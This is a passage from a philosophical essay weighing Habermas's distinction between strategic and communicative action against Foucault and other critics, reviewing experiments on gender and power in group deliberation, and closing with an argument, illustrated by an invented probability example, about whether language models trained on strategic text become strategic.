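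The success claim covers every speaker. It fits some managers, who ask "Any objections?" only so that they can write "staff consulted" on a form, and some nurses, who answer "No" only to catch a bus. Both are acting strategically in Habermas's sense, and such cases are not rare. But the claim must also fit a manager who would be sorry to hear about the appointment too late. Suppose Ben says, "Actually, the fourteenth is difficult." The first kind of manager treats this as an obstacle and gets round it by glancing at the clock and asking whether anybody would like to swap with Ben. The second learns something from it, and either changes the schedule or explains why she can't and listens to his answer.

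A defender of the success claim might point out that the considerate manager also wants a ward that runs smoothly and nurses who stay, but Habermas never denied that people who act communicatively have goals of their own. If "aiming at success" covers everyone who speaks for a purpose, the claim is true of her but doesn't contradict him. It would contradict him if it meant that she treats Ben merely as a factor to influence, but she doesn't. The defender could still insist that she deceives herself. The theory of systematically distorted communication allows for this, but the defender would need evidence of it in her case, and her changing the schedule would be strange evidence.

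Habermas has to reject the claim that everyone always aims at success. If it were true, there would be no communicative action, and what we call agreement would only be compliance. A single sincere manager is enough to refute it. His larger thesis, that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones, needs much more support. Most commentators doubt his argument for that thesis, but their doubts don't support the claim about success.

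### Strategy without a strategist

Readers often credit Foucault with the success claim because he calls so many things strategic. The translator of Honneth's *The Critique of Power*, which compares Foucault with Habermas and others, summarizes Foucault's view of society as a field of strategic interaction in which people confront one another in a "perpetual battle". Allen once accused Foucault of a "narrow and impoverished" idea of social life in which all interaction is strategic.

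Habermas and Foucault both use the word "strategic", but about different things. For Habermas, acting strategically means taking a certain attitude towards the hearer, which the same person may have one day and not the next. Foucault in the 1970s was describing arrangements. *Could you define the sense you give the word 'political'?*, in Truth and Power, recalls two of his phrases from that period, that power is "both intentional and nonsubjective" and that it is the name of "a complex strategical situation in a particular society". People act on purpose, but nobody need have intended the pattern their actions add up to.

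The ward meeting could have developed like this. Some years ago a nurse filed a grievance about a schedule, and the personnel office responded by requiring managers to consult staff. One manager put the question at the end of the agenda because patients' business came first. Another began showing the draft to the senior nurses early because they spotted mistakes. Somebody designed a form with one line for objections. Each had a sensible local aim, and none wanted to keep junior nurses quiet. Still, the schedule now passes every month without an objection, and the paperwork records that everyone had a say. Foucault could rightly call this a strategy, and Habermas could rightly observe that the present manager, who inherited the routine and asks her question in earnest, is not acting strategically.

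By 1982 Foucault had distinguished three meanings of "strategy": the means someone chooses for an end, the way a player seeks an advantage by acting on what he expects others to do and what he thinks they expect of him, and the methods that deprive an opponent of the means to fight. He warned that these meanings come together in war and games but must be kept apart elsewhere. Habermas's usage is close to the second. When Foucault speaks of a strategy of power, he mostly means the first, which covers everything people use to put power into effect or keep it going. Ingram thinks Foucault's picture resembles what the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer called play, in which the game draws the players along, more than it resembles the calculating individuals of game theory.

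*Foucault and the Strategic Model of Power* (2014) answers Allen's complaint by pointing out that from 1978 Foucault replaced the strategic model with the idea of acting on the actions of others. Advising people is one way to do that, so the later concept doesn't commit him to the view that all interaction is strategic.

### Promises, commands and protests

Ingram goes further and argues that each man's concept needs the other's. He uses the example of a promise. Suppose the manager promises Ben that he can have Christmas off. Ben may accept and book a flight, ask for New Year instead, or decline because he would rather not owe her anything. By giving him these new possible responses, she has exercised power in Foucault's sense. But she hasn't manipulated him, and Habermas would call the exchange communicative. Foucault's concept also depends on Habermas's, because power relations need somebody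 who is free to act otherwise, and a person who couldn't refuse the promise would not be free in this way. Ingram adds, following Kant, that a false promise succeeds only because people ordinarily make and accept promises freely.

This works well for promises but less well for threats. A threat needs only a hearer who understands it and believes that the speaker will carry it out, not a background of honest dealing. Ingram can say that the two concepts belong together partly because he uses "strategic" in Foucault's broad sense. He concedes that Foucault and Habermas would both have thought the reconciliation preposterous, and says that neither really understood the other.

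Habermas moved some way in this direction. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* he separated commands that rest on force from those that rest on moral authority. He later told his critics that there is "a continuum" between power that rests on mere custom and power that has become normative authority. Ingram explains that he had to, because people first learn "Tell the truth!" as an order with a punishment behind it and only later see a reason for it. The manager's "Let me know by Friday" probably falls somewhere along this continuum. Some nurses obey because managers have always set deadlines, some because they see that somebody has to, and a few don't know which of these is their reason.

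He also came to approve of some strategic action. *Habermas and Foucault* (Biebricher 2007) traces the change from 1981, when Habermas noted that citizens may pursue their own success within the limits of the law, to *Between Facts and Norms*, where he accepted that strategic action by citizens can be legitimate as well as legal. Biebricher therefore proposes using Habermas's theory to judge whether a government's decisions are legitimate, and Foucault's studies of how states govern to find where a state is strong and where it is vulnerable. Junior nurses who conclude that the monthly consultation is a sham might use Habermas's theory to explain what is wrong with it and Foucault's studies to see that the hospital depends on their overtime.

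The proposal is sensible, but it leaves the hard question to Habermas's half. If the nurses refuse overtime until the manager changes the question, they are applying pressure to make the discussion fairer. The senior nurses may believe the discussion is already fair, and they can apply pressure too. Knowing where the hospital is vulnerable isn't enough to decide which group to support.

### Plot on winning and being understood

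Elections cause more trouble for Habermas's distinction than staff meetings do. Suppose a woman runs for mayor because she wants the buses to run later. To get later buses she has to win, and to win she needs a majority to see the matter roughly as she does. The political theorist Martín Plot (2009) argues in *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit* that Habermas's theory has no place for someone like her. Reaching an understanding with voters is a means for her, since it brings votes, and also an end, since she wants a town that agrees to run later buses.

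Plot rejects Habermas's view that strategic and communicative action are separate types. He agrees with the sociologist Hans Joas that the distinction can be defended only as one between aspects of the same action. An election campaign, for example, is both strategic and communicative throughout.

Plot blames part of the problem on Habermas's habit of imagining one speaker and one hearer. The German sociologist Georg Simmel observed that a group of three differs in kind from a pair, because a pair ceases to exist if either member leaves, while members of a larger group can feel that the group exists over and above them and hand responsibility to it. A candidate speaks to thousands, and a sentence that encourages some will infuriate others. She often wins a majority by antagonizing the rest. For Plot, democratic speech aims at understanding with a majority that will last for a while. He thinks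 agreement among everyone is neither attainable nor desirable.

Plot also objects to how Habermas treats the effects people bring about by speaking, which Austin called perlocutionary. Austin's category includes encouraging, consoling and persuading, but Habermas's examples run from frightening and annoying people to misleading and humiliating them, which makes it easy for him to treat such effects as strategic. Plot is right that this choice of examples biases the argument. Habermas would have done better to use his own test of whether an influence still works once the speaker announces it. Telling someone "I'm trying to cheer you up" may well cheer them up, but an announced attempt to mislead them would probably fail.

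Plot quotes a strict definition from Habermas, on which every participant must pursue "only illocutionary aims", meaning aims that a speaker achieves simply by having hearers understand and accept what she says. No campaign speech meets this definition, but Habermas's looser account leaves room for Plot's mayoral candidate because it lets people keep their own goals within a shared view of the situation. It would separate a candidate who stops telling a false story about the bus company, even though it is winning her votes, from one who keeps telling it. Both want to win and want voters to understand them, but they give up different aims when the two conflict. Plot's criticism counts against sorting every action into one of two categories, but it doesn't support the success claim, because his candidate really does seek an understanding with voters.

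### Arguing that it is all power

The reply that Habermas and his defenders rely on most is that the critics refute themselves. He took the idea from his friend and colleague Karl-Otto Apel. A performative self-contradiction is a clash between what a person asserts and what he has to assume in order to assert it. Someone who says aloud "I am not speaking" commits a simple one. Against a sweeping critic of discourse, the charge goes like this:

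1. The critic asserts that people accept things as true because of power, and publishes the assertion.
2. By publishing it, he invites readers to accept it because the evidence supports it, and to object if the evidence does not.
3. On his own theory, readers accept things because of power and not because of evidence.
4. He must therefore exempt his own assertion, or stop inviting anyone to accept it for reasons.

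Habermas also argues that anyone who invites others to weigh reasons takes on all the ideal presuppositions, so the critic relies on them while attacking them.

The charge doesn't apply to the claims about influence and inequality. Foucault could consistently write that his book on prisons would change what readers do and that it was accurate. He could also warn readers that they would believe him too readily because he was a professor at the Collège de France, which would give them a reason to check his footnotes. The charge does apply to an author who tells his readers that all speakers, himself included, are only trying to get their way, since he has removed their reason to take his word for it. He might still be right that no one ever accepts anything for reasons, though nobody could then give anyone a reason to believe it. The charge shows that people can't consistently argue for certain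 positions, but it doesn't show that those positions are false.

Whether the objection applies to Foucault depends on which of his texts one reads. Ingram takes him to hold that every claim to truth is a little illegitimate, and quotes his line from the early 1970s that "all knowledge rests on injustice". But Foucault was explaining Nietzsche when he wrote that, and in 1984 he called the reduction of truth to concealed power a horrible exaggeration. The later remark is the better guide to what he was willing to defend.

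Even if the charge succeeds against someone, it shows only that critics need a norm. Anyone who criticizes the monthly meeting for silencing Ben relies on some standard by which silencing people is wrong. Habermas wants to conclude that this standard is his own, that it holds for everyone, and that it is built into language. Each of these conclusions needs a separate argument.

Charles Taylor also found a performative contradiction in Foucault but, according to *Foucault's Ethics of Power*, drew a different conclusion from it than Habermas did. Taylor thought that Foucault's histories depended on freedom and truth, two goods Foucault refused to acknowledge, and that readers should try to recover them. Habermas thought Foucault's theory needed a justification for criticizing anything. Since the two found the same contradiction but proposed different norms to fix it, the contradiction alone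 can't show which norm Foucault was relying on.

The charge also does not make the norm universal, because a man can argue in good faith with some people and refuse to argue with others. A patriarch might debate household rules with his brothers, give way when one of them has the better case, and never ask his wife. He respects sincerity, equal voice and freedom from coercion, but only among the men. The presupposition that nobody may exclude anyone is the hardest of the ideal presuppositions to derive from the mere fact that he argues, and it is the one the critics care about most.

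Habermas answers the patriarch that nobody becomes convinced of a rule by silencing the people who might object to it. A good reason is a reason for anyone, so a person who shuts out an objector can't know whether the objection was sound. If the patriarch cares whether his rules are right, he has a motive to hear his wife out. But this doesn't oblige him to treat her as an equal, since he might listen to her as a judge listens to a witness and then decide with his brothers.

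The charge concerns arguing, and people do much else with language. Habermas replies that nobody can avoid argument forever, because everyday life depends on people answering for what they say and do. That is probably true of every society, but answering to somebody for something is a much weaker requirement than the full list of ideal presuppositions. Apel thought the argument gave morality an ultimate foundation, whereas Habermas regarded his account of the presuppositions as fallible and claimed only that nobody had found an alternative to them.

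He also admitted that someone might treat others as equals while arguing and stop as soon as the argument ended. Han-Pile, in *Foucault, Normativity and Critique as a Practice of the Self*, distinguishes between asking how something is possible and asking whether it is permissible. By that distinction, if Habermas is right about the presuppositions, he has explained how arguing is possible, but not whether the manager may fix the July schedule without arguing about it. To answer that, he has to add the principle that a norm of action is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences of its being generally followed. The critics can doubt this principle without refuting themselves, because people can argue without accepting it.

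### What the critics can answer

Foucault has several answers, some better than others. One is to claim less. Biebricher quotes him saying that he refuses to tell people what to do and only describes how things seem to him to have gone, so that "the possible paths of attack are delineated". On this view, people in struggles can choose whether to use his books. But he is still making a claim to truth, however modest. If the Paris prison timetable he prints had never existed, prisoners' groups would have had no use for his book.

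Another answer comes from Foucault's last lectures, in 1984, on *parrhesia*, the ancient practice of speaking the truth frankly and at some risk. The Cynics, for example, tried to show the truth of their teaching by the way they lived. Ingram suggests that a critic might justify himself in the same way, by conduct instead of argument. He notes that Habermas partly agrees, since Habermas holds that speakers prove their sincerity mostly by acting consistently. A nurse who always tells managers what she thinks, and accepts the consequences, shows that she means it, but she still needs evidence, such as the minutes of past meetings, to show that the consultation is a sham.

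Foucault's best answer is that argument has rules but they do not need the foundation Habermas gives them. In a 1984 interview he contrasted polemics, in which people merely defend themselves, with dialogue. In the serious exchange of questions and answers, he said, the rights of each person are "in some sense immanent in the discussion". The questioner may remain unconvinced, point out a contradiction, ask for more information or find fault with the reasoning. Ingram thinks this sounds like Habermas, and the list does resemble Alexy's rules. But Foucault ties the rights to a dialogue that two people have already entered, and does not claim that speaking a language commits anyone to entering one. He can therefore accept every rule he needs for argument without contradicting anything he wrote about power.

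Foucault was similarly willing to keep consensus as "a critical idea", which meant asking of any power relation how much of it people have not consented to, and whether that much is necessary. He opposed the absence of consensus but would not go so far as to be for consensus. Ingram takes these remarks to show that Foucault, too, appeals to unconstrained dialogue as a standard. I think they show less than that, because one can object to the way the schedule passes without believing that the nurses would all agree on another if they talked long enough.

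Mouffe can reply, as she can to Knops, that she offers reasons to readers who already share her allegiance to liberty and equality.

Allen's answer begins from a debate among Seyla Benhabib, Judith Butler and Fraser in *Feminist Contentions* (1995), which *The Politics of Our Selves* (Allen 2008) recounts. Benhabib argued that a critic can't simply borrow her standards from her own culture, because any culture contains competing stories about what matters and she has to justify choosing one of them. Butler replied that power runs through the concepts a critic uses and the position she speaks from. She thought that critics could still have norms, and that everyone who criticizes does so under this condition. She distrusted the idea of a standpoint beyond power, even a hypothetical one, and suspected that appealing to one was the subtlest way of exercising power. Fraser argued that they didn't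 have to choose between these views, because people's capacity for criticism can come from their culture and still be real.

Allen's own view is close to Fraser's. The charge of self-contradiction assumes that a claim can't be valid if power helped to form it. Allen rejects this assumption because she thinks power and validity are always entangled, so a critic can say that power shaped her own argument and still offer it as a good one. In a 2026 interview, Oxford Political Review's *Problematising Genealogy Is to History What Psychoanalysis Is to the Practical Self-Relation*, she describes her starting point as the situation of feminist theorists who stand within the relations of power that they criticize. A woman may be subordinate by gender and dominant by race or class, so she has to expect blind spots in her own theory as well as in her opponents'.

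This position is consistent, but Benhabib's question remains, because a critic who admits that she inherited her standards still has to say why she uses these and not others from the same inheritance. Allen can give reasons to people who share enough of that inheritance. Habermas wanted reasons that nobody could reject, and accusing critics of self-contradiction doesn't provide them.

### Which claim each critic supports

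Nobody in this dispute gives a good argument for the success claim. Lyotard comes closest when he describes speech as a contest, but he doesn't prove the claim. Foucault came near it when he modelled power on war, but he gave that model up.

Foucault's later definition of power supports the claim about influence for every utterance, since informing someone counts as influencing them. His histories of the confession and the prison support the claim about inequality for places where one person listens, judges and keeps the file. Bourdieu, Kohn, Fraser, Young and Sanders support it for courts, committees, households and public meetings, and Langton and Hornsby support it for one terrible kind of misunderstanding. These writers show that inequality can spoil formally open discussions, but not that it spoils every discussion. Mouffe tries to extend the point to every agreement, and her arguments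 show that any agreement may have left someone out.

Allen has the best case for the word "every", because all speakers, including the manager and Ben, were once children who took in norms from people with power over them. Yet she rejects the success claim. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Politics of Our Selves* quotes her view that power will never disappear from any human social world, and her insistence that "moments of mutual recognition" happen within it. She and Habermas both think that the manager and Ben could have such a moment over the July schedule. She doubts that either of them could be sure it had happened, and Habermas can offer them no test except further discussion.

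## What studies of real discussions show about power

Researchers can time how long people speak in a discussion, ask whom the others found influential, compare opinions before and after, and count small words in transcripts. These measures bear on the inequality claim, that every exchange takes place under unequal conditions. They also test the prediction by Fraser, Young and Sanders that a discussion can be open to everyone and still favour the people who already have more standing. No researcher, however, can settle Allen's doubt about the exchange between Ben and the ward manager.

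### Who speaks, and who seems to matter

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five. They recruited students and other residents in a small town on the American mid-Atlantic coast and a city in the Mountain West. They randomly set the number of women in each group, from zero to five, and used a roll of dice to choose whether the group would decide by majority or unanimous vote.

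Each group had to choose the "most just" way to share out money that its members would later earn. The options ran from letting everyone keep their own earnings to dividing everything equally. The members didn't yet know that the work would be correcting spelling mistakes, so they couldn't tell who would earn most. An assistant read out the instructions and then sat apart. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured their share of the talking time.

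Karpowitz and his colleagues compared eight kinds of mixed-gender group. Men spoke significantly more than women in five of them, and women did not speak significantly more than men in any. In five-person groups with one woman and majority rule, the woman took 13 percent of the speaking time and the average man took 22 percent, compared with 20 percent each if everyone spoke equally. In a discussion of average length, about 25 minutes, that gives her a little over three minutes and him nearly five and a half.

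After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member of the group. People who had talked more got more votes. In groups that had one or two women and a male majority and decided by majority rule, a woman got the most votes, alone or tied, 13 percent of the time. If gender had made no difference, the figure would have been about 30 percent.

The researchers had asked everyone's views beforehand, so they could allow for the possibility that the women stayed quiet because somebody else had already made their point or because they wanted different things from the men. The gap in talking time remained. Their evidence that talking produces influence is weaker. They estimate that 59 percent of the effect that the rule and the number of women had on the influence gap came through the gap in talking time. But they did not assign talking time at random, and people may also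 talk longer because the others already defer to them.

The study is limited too, because all the participants were white, every group discussed the same topic, and there were only six to ten groups of each mixed type. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily.

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant studied how women are interrupted when they speak. When a group had few women and decided by majority rule, interruptions of women were negative on balance, and the women then seemed less influential both to themselves and to others. This is close to what Young called internal exclusion, because the women could speak but did not get a proper hearing.

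Later experiments found similar gaps in other settings. Hardt, Mayer and Rincke (2024), in *Who Does the Talking Here?*, randomly assigned people to teams of four that met in an online audio chat. They chose a task that men and women do equally well alone, so that a team's gender mix could affect its results only through communication. In mixed teams, men still did far more of the talking. All-male teams talked more than all-female teams and outperformed both all-female and mixed teams. Talking was useful in this task, so the women's smaller share can't be explained simply as a choice to avoid pointless talk.

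Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), in *Strength in Numbers?*, report two field experiments. In the first, teams with a male majority gave women disproportionately little influence and seldom chose a woman to represent the team to outsiders. The researchers found the same in the second, which had a larger sample and a different setting. An earlier version of the work, *Strength in Numbers*, followed teams through an academic year, so the gaps are not limited to strangers who meet for half an hour. Teammates were less likely to see a woman as influential if she was the only woman on the team than if the team was mostly women.

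All these experiments concern gender. They give good evidence that gender often affects who speaks and whose views carry weight, but no direct evidence about rank, class or race. In some conditions the gender gap was small or absent, so the experiments support a claim about many discussions but not all.

### Whose opinions move

Talking time is not a reliable measure of how much a person persuades others. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, therefore looked at opinions instead. It used 21 Deliberative Polls, a method developed by one of its co-authors, the political scientist James Fishkin. The organizers draw a random sample of citizens and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then talk in randomly assigned small groups with a moderator and put questions to panels of experts. They fill in anonymous questionnaires before and after.

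The polls took place in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. They involved 5,736 people in 372 groups, about 15 to a group. Since most groups discussed several issues, the researchers had 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue.

The researchers call it "domination" when a group's average opinion moves towards the view that its advantaged members held at the start, a much narrower sense than Foucault's. They counted men, people with more education and people with higher incomes as advantaged. Suppose opinions run from 0 (against a policy) to 1 (for it). A group starts with an average of 0.6, and its better-educated members start with an average of 0.8. If the group ends at 0.65, it has moved 0.05 towards the better-educated members' starting view, and if it ends at 0.55, it has moved 0.05 away from it.

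On average, the groups hardly moved. The mean shift was 0.008 towards the men's view, 0.013 away from the view of the better educated, and almost zero for income. For comparison, a group of 20 would shift by 0.015 if three people each moved by a tenth of the scale. For gender, education and income alike, slightly fewer than half the cases moved towards the view of the advantaged. Individual participants did change their answers, by about 0.2 on average.

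This result is the best evidence against the view that discussion routinely spreads the opinions of the privileged to everyone else, but it is weaker where the men and women in a group start with almost the same average opinion. In those cases "towards the men's view" is close to an arbitrary direction, and shifts in an arbitrary direction average out to zero. The result is therefore most informative about issues on which the two sides began well apart.

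Luskin and his colleagues also report that advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, the advantaged slightly further. Part of that movement would probably happen even without persuasion. People answer surveys a little differently each time, so if two small sets of people happen to give very different answers on the first survey, their answers will tend to be closer on the second.

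The researchers infer from the near-zero averages that the participants were mostly weighing arguments and evidence, because ordinary social pressure would have pulled groups towards their advantaged members. That is plausible, but the briefing papers and the experts could have moved everyone's views in the same way. If so, the power that matters would lie with whoever chose the arguments for the papers, and comparing men with women within the groups would not detect it.

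*Beyond Polarization* (2026) bears more directly on what changes minds. It finds a correlation between changes of opinion after deliberation and selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, though the correlation varies with how the researchers define argument quality. Young would have expected that variation, since she thought that people mistake the manners of courts and seminars for reason itself. Still, if reasons had no influence of their own, there would be little cause to expect any correlation.

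These results don't contradict the experiments on talking time. Luskin and his colleagues say they measure changes of opinion, not inequalities in the conversation. Ben could speak for two minutes and Anna for ten, and the group could still end up no closer to Anna's opinion. That would partly reassure Habermas, who cares whether inequality determines the result, but it would reassure Sanders less, because she considers the unequal speaking time itself a wrong.

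### Echoing the powerful

Both kinds of study depend on volunteers who know that researchers are watching. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) instead used records of discussions that people held for their own purposes. It covers 240,436 exchanges between volunteer Wikipedia editors, who argue on "talk pages" about changes to articles, and 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and judges in 204 US Supreme Court cases.

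They measured how far people echo one another in words that carry little meaning, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. People tend to do this without noticing. For articles, the score of a person replying to somebody is:

P(reply contains an article, given that the remark did) − P(reply contains an article)

Suppose Ben uses an article in 60 percent of all his replies to the manager, but in 70 percent of his replies to remarks in which she used one. His score is 10 points. Subtracting the 60 percent removes Ben's usual rate of using articles and leaves the part that seems to respond to hers. The researchers did the same for seven other classes of word, 451 words in all.

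The hypothesis was that people with less power would echo others more. At the Supreme Court, lawyers echoed the judges more than the judges echoed them, and echoed the Chief Justice more than they did the other judges. On Wikipedia, editors echoed administrators, who can delete pages and block other users, more than they echoed ordinary editors.

Administrators echoed others more than ordinary editors did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But they had already done so often before the community elected them, so the trait seems to have come before the office. After their election they echoed others less, and others echoed them more. Candidates who lost their elections echoed others more afterwards. This before-and-after comparison is the strongest part of the work, because a promotion changes a person's standing quickly but leaves their personality much the same.

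People also had power over those who needed something from them. Lawyers echoed judges who later voted against them more than they echoed judges who later voted for them. The judges who later voted for a lawyer's side echoed that lawyer more than the other judges did. Female lawyers echoed the judges more than male lawyers did, while the judges echoed male lawyers more than female lawyers. The researchers could not tell whether the gender difference reflects women's lower standing or a difference in how men and women talk.

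The effects are small. A program that guessed from echoing alone which of two people had the higher status was right 70.4 percent of the time at the Court and 57.7 percent on Wikipedia, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A program that counted all the words was almost perfect at the Court, because lawyers say things like "Your honor", but it failed when the researchers applied it to Wikipedia. Echoing still predicted status when the program was applied from one setting to the other, but with only 55 to 57 percent accuracy.

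Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018) seriously challenge the whole finding in *Not that much power*. They tested the link between power and echoing in two datasets and found that it vanished or reversed once they controlled for simple features of the text, such as the length of what people said. A long remark is likely to contain an article and may also draw a long reply, which is likely to contain one too, so the second speaker seems to echo the first. The before-and-after comparison on Wikipedia rules out personality as an explanation but not length, since people may write differently once they hold office.

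Even when one speaker does echo another, the echo is hard to interpret. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023), which reviews earlier research, lists liking, agreement and a wish for approval among the things echoing may signal. It also cites a 2015 study by Noble and Fernández, in which a person's central place in a network of contacts could matter more than formal status. The evidence from echoing is therefore suggestive at best, and too weak to establish who holds power in a particular conversation.

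### What would show what speakers are after

None of this supports the success claim, that every speaker aims to get his or her way. A man who talks for 22 percent of the time may be trying to win, or he may sincerely want to know what justice requires and not have noticed that a woman opposite has tried twice to speak. Measuring how long he talks doesn't show which is true. Similarly, a person can move towards a colleague's opinion because the colleague bullied her or because he was right.

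Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and his colleagues found much the same pattern of echoing among Supreme Court lawyers, who are there to win, and Wikipedia editors, who are mostly trying to improve an article together. They chose the two settings partly for this contrast. Because the measure gives similar results for people who compete and people who cooperate, we can't use it to tell whether a given speaker is competing or cooperating.

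To detect a speaker's aims, an experimenter would have to make being understood conflict with getting one's way, and see which the speaker gives up. The task that Karpowitz and his colleagues used would suit this well. Before the discussion, the experimenter could privately tell one member that the work will be correcting spelling, and that he did better than the others on a practice test. He would then gain if everyone keeps what they earn, but only while the others think he is as ignorant as they are. The experimenter could see whether he tells them.

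The experiment should also randomly vary whether the informed participant knows that the others will later learn what he knew, or knows that they never will. Separately, it should randomly vary whether his pay depends on the rule they choose. If people speak up only when they would otherwise be found out, they are protecting their reputation. If many speak up when it lowers their pay and nobody could ever find out, that counts against the claim that everyone always aims at success.

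After the vote, the experimenter could also offer each member a free chance to correct any false impression and reopen the matter. This is a version of Habermas's test of whether an influence survives when the speaker states its aim. It relies on what people do rather than on their accounts of their motives, which may be wrong.

In such an experiment, volunteers who hear the word "just" may behave better than they do at work, and someone who deceives himself thoroughly might not regard his silence as concealment. The experiment would also show only how common each aim is in one setting, not what language is for. But its results could count against the success claim, which studies of talking time and echoing can't do.

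### What changes in the rules do

The inequality claim is easier to study because a researcher can change the conditions and watch what happens. Karpowitz and his colleagues expected a unanimity rule to help whoever is outnumbered, since every member then has a veto and the group has a reason to hear everyone. This is the average percentage of the talking time that each man and each woman took in their mixed groups:

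| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 13.0 | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 16.3 | 24.0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

Requiring a unanimous decision raised a lone woman's share of speaking time from 13 to nearly 18 percent. It also helped a lone man, who spoke for almost 29 percent of the time in a group with four women. Under majority rule, women had to outnumber men four to one before they spoke as much as men did. The researchers therefore recommend unanimity where women are few and majority rule where they are a large majority.

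They write that the gap between men's and women's shares of the talk disappears under the right conditions, but "shrinks" would be safer for unanimity. With two women, the gap is 5.6 points under majority rule, which they count as significant, and 4.0 points under unanimity, which they don't, based on six groups. In the table, a woman's share under unanimity stays between 17 and 18 percent whether she is alone or one of four, and the gap widens as the number of women rises because the remaining men talk more. The general finding, that the effect of the number of women depends on the decision rule, rests on all 64 mixed groups and is firmer than any single line of the table.

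The votes on influence follow the same pattern. In groups with one or two women, a woman was voted most influential 25 percent of the time under unanimity, about what one would expect if gender played no part, and 13 percent under majority rule. In groups with three or four women, where the expected share was about 70 percent, a woman was voted most influential 53 percent of the time under unanimity and 73 percent under majority rule. Women also spoke for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority, while men did not speak significantly longer among men. This modestly supports Fraser's idea that people with less power benefit from an arena of their own.

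These results count against Mouffe's view that the obstacles to Habermas's ideal are built into discussion, because at least one obstacle grew or shrank depending on the randomly assigned rule. She could fairly reply that someone still has to choose the rule, and that every rule in the table favours somebody.

A unanimity rule also gives people a reason to press the last dissenter, and Karpowitz and his colleagues acknowledge that it may push minorities to give in eventually. Luskin and his colleagues think that any task requiring a joint decision encourages people to go along with whichever view is gaining ground, and gives the socially confident more room to assert themselves. Unanimity gives a lone woman more speaking time, but if she disagrees, the other four members have a reason to pressure her. Two of Habermas's ideal presuppositions, equal voice and freedom from pressure, can therefore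 conflict.

Deliberative Polls avoid this by not asking groups to reach a decision. Their organizers also discourage votes and shows of hands, and assign people to groups at random so that each group contains varied opinions. Luskin and his colleagues credit these features for the lack of domination, but all 21 polls used them, so the polls alone can't show which of them matters or whether any does. A hospital can't avoid group decisions, because its staff meetings have to settle questions such as who works on Saturday.

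Moderation is the obvious remedy and the least tested one here. The groups that Karpowitz and his colleagues studied had no moderator, and those that Luskin and his colleagues studied had a light-handed one, but the groups differ in so many other ways that comparing them gives little evidence of the moderator's effect. Karpowitz and his colleagues add that moderators usually try to get a range of views aired rather than to divide up the speaking time, and tend to pay no attention to gender, so a moderator can do the job well by that standard and leave the gap unchanged. To test whether a different instruction, such as asking the quietest person first, would close the gap, researchers would need to run another experiment like Karpowitz's with a moderator in half the groups.

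## What a model learns from text written for strategic ends

People write a great deal of text to get something from a reader, including advertisements, campaign leaflets, begging emails, and a ward manager's friendly note asking for comments on a schedule she has already fixed. Language models learn from all of it, but pretraining doesn't make a model take on whatever orientation prevails in its training text. The argument that a model will be strategic if most human text is strategic rests on the same mistaken assumption as the inheritance claim, but replaces Habermas's picture of language with his critics'.

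### Continuing many kinds of writer

During pretraining, a model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next piece more probable, and repeats this over an enormous number of passages, including sermons, phishing emails and shift rotas. To predict well, the model has to use the text so far as evidence about who is writing. A model that continued every text like a salesman would predict sermons badly.

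Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this into a formula. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next thing somebody writes, and z the writer's unstated beliefs, emotions and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The probability of a continuation u is a weighted average over the kinds of writer z who might be at work, such as an honest colleague or a manipulator. Each kind's probability of continuing with u is weighted by p(z | c), the probability of that kind of writer given the conversation c. The number of manipulators in the training text affects the result through p(z | c), which a few words of context can change a great deal.

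Kang and colleagues compared seven open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They took conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs, and dialogues between two people working on a task, and had each model write the next human turn. The untuned models assigned human replies roughly the same probability as their own output. The tuned models assigned their own output a very high probability and human replies a much lower one. This fits the view that pretraining teaches a model to write like a wide range of people and that tuning narrows the range to one voice.

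The comparison doesn't show that a model can tell a sincere writer from a scheming one, since the researchers measured only how closely the models matched human talk. Kang and colleagues also warn that untuned models may lose track of a person's intentions over a long conversation, which matters here because a manipulator's aim may show only at the end.

Their argument also assumes that the training text represents human talk, which Sanders and Young would not accept. People who speak less in meetings may well also write less of what ends up on the web, and nobody has a record of the message a junior nurse decided not to send.

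### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model learns only from messages in which nurses ask colleagues to swap shifts. Sincere writers, who want the swap only if the colleague finds it fair, send 30 percent of the messages. Strategic writers, who want the swap regardless, send the other 70 percent. The sentence "If it doesn't suit you, just say no" is a cue of good faith that appears in 80 percent of the sincere messages and 10 percent of the strategic ones.

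Out of 1,000 messages, 300 are sincere and 700 are strategic. The cue appears in 240 of the sincere messages and 70 of the strategic ones. A message with the cue is therefore sincere with probability 240/310, or about 77 percent, even though most messages are strategic.

Now a colleague answers that she can't do it, and the model has to write the next message. If sincere writers always reply "No problem" and strategic ones always reply "After all I did for you at Easter?", a model that has learned the collection well will write "No problem" about 77 percent of the time. If somebody runs it twice from the same point, it may write a different reply each time, because the messages so far fit both kinds of writer.

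Next, suppose the strategic writers notice how well the sentence works and put it in 60 percent of their messages. Then 420 strategic messages contain it, and the probability that a message with the cue is sincere falls to 240/660, or about 36 percent. The share of strategic messages has not changed. To cause the same fall without any extra faking, that share would have to rise from 70 to about 93 percent. In general,

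odds that the writer is sincere = (sincere messages / strategic messages) × (cue rate among the sincere / cue rate among the strategic)

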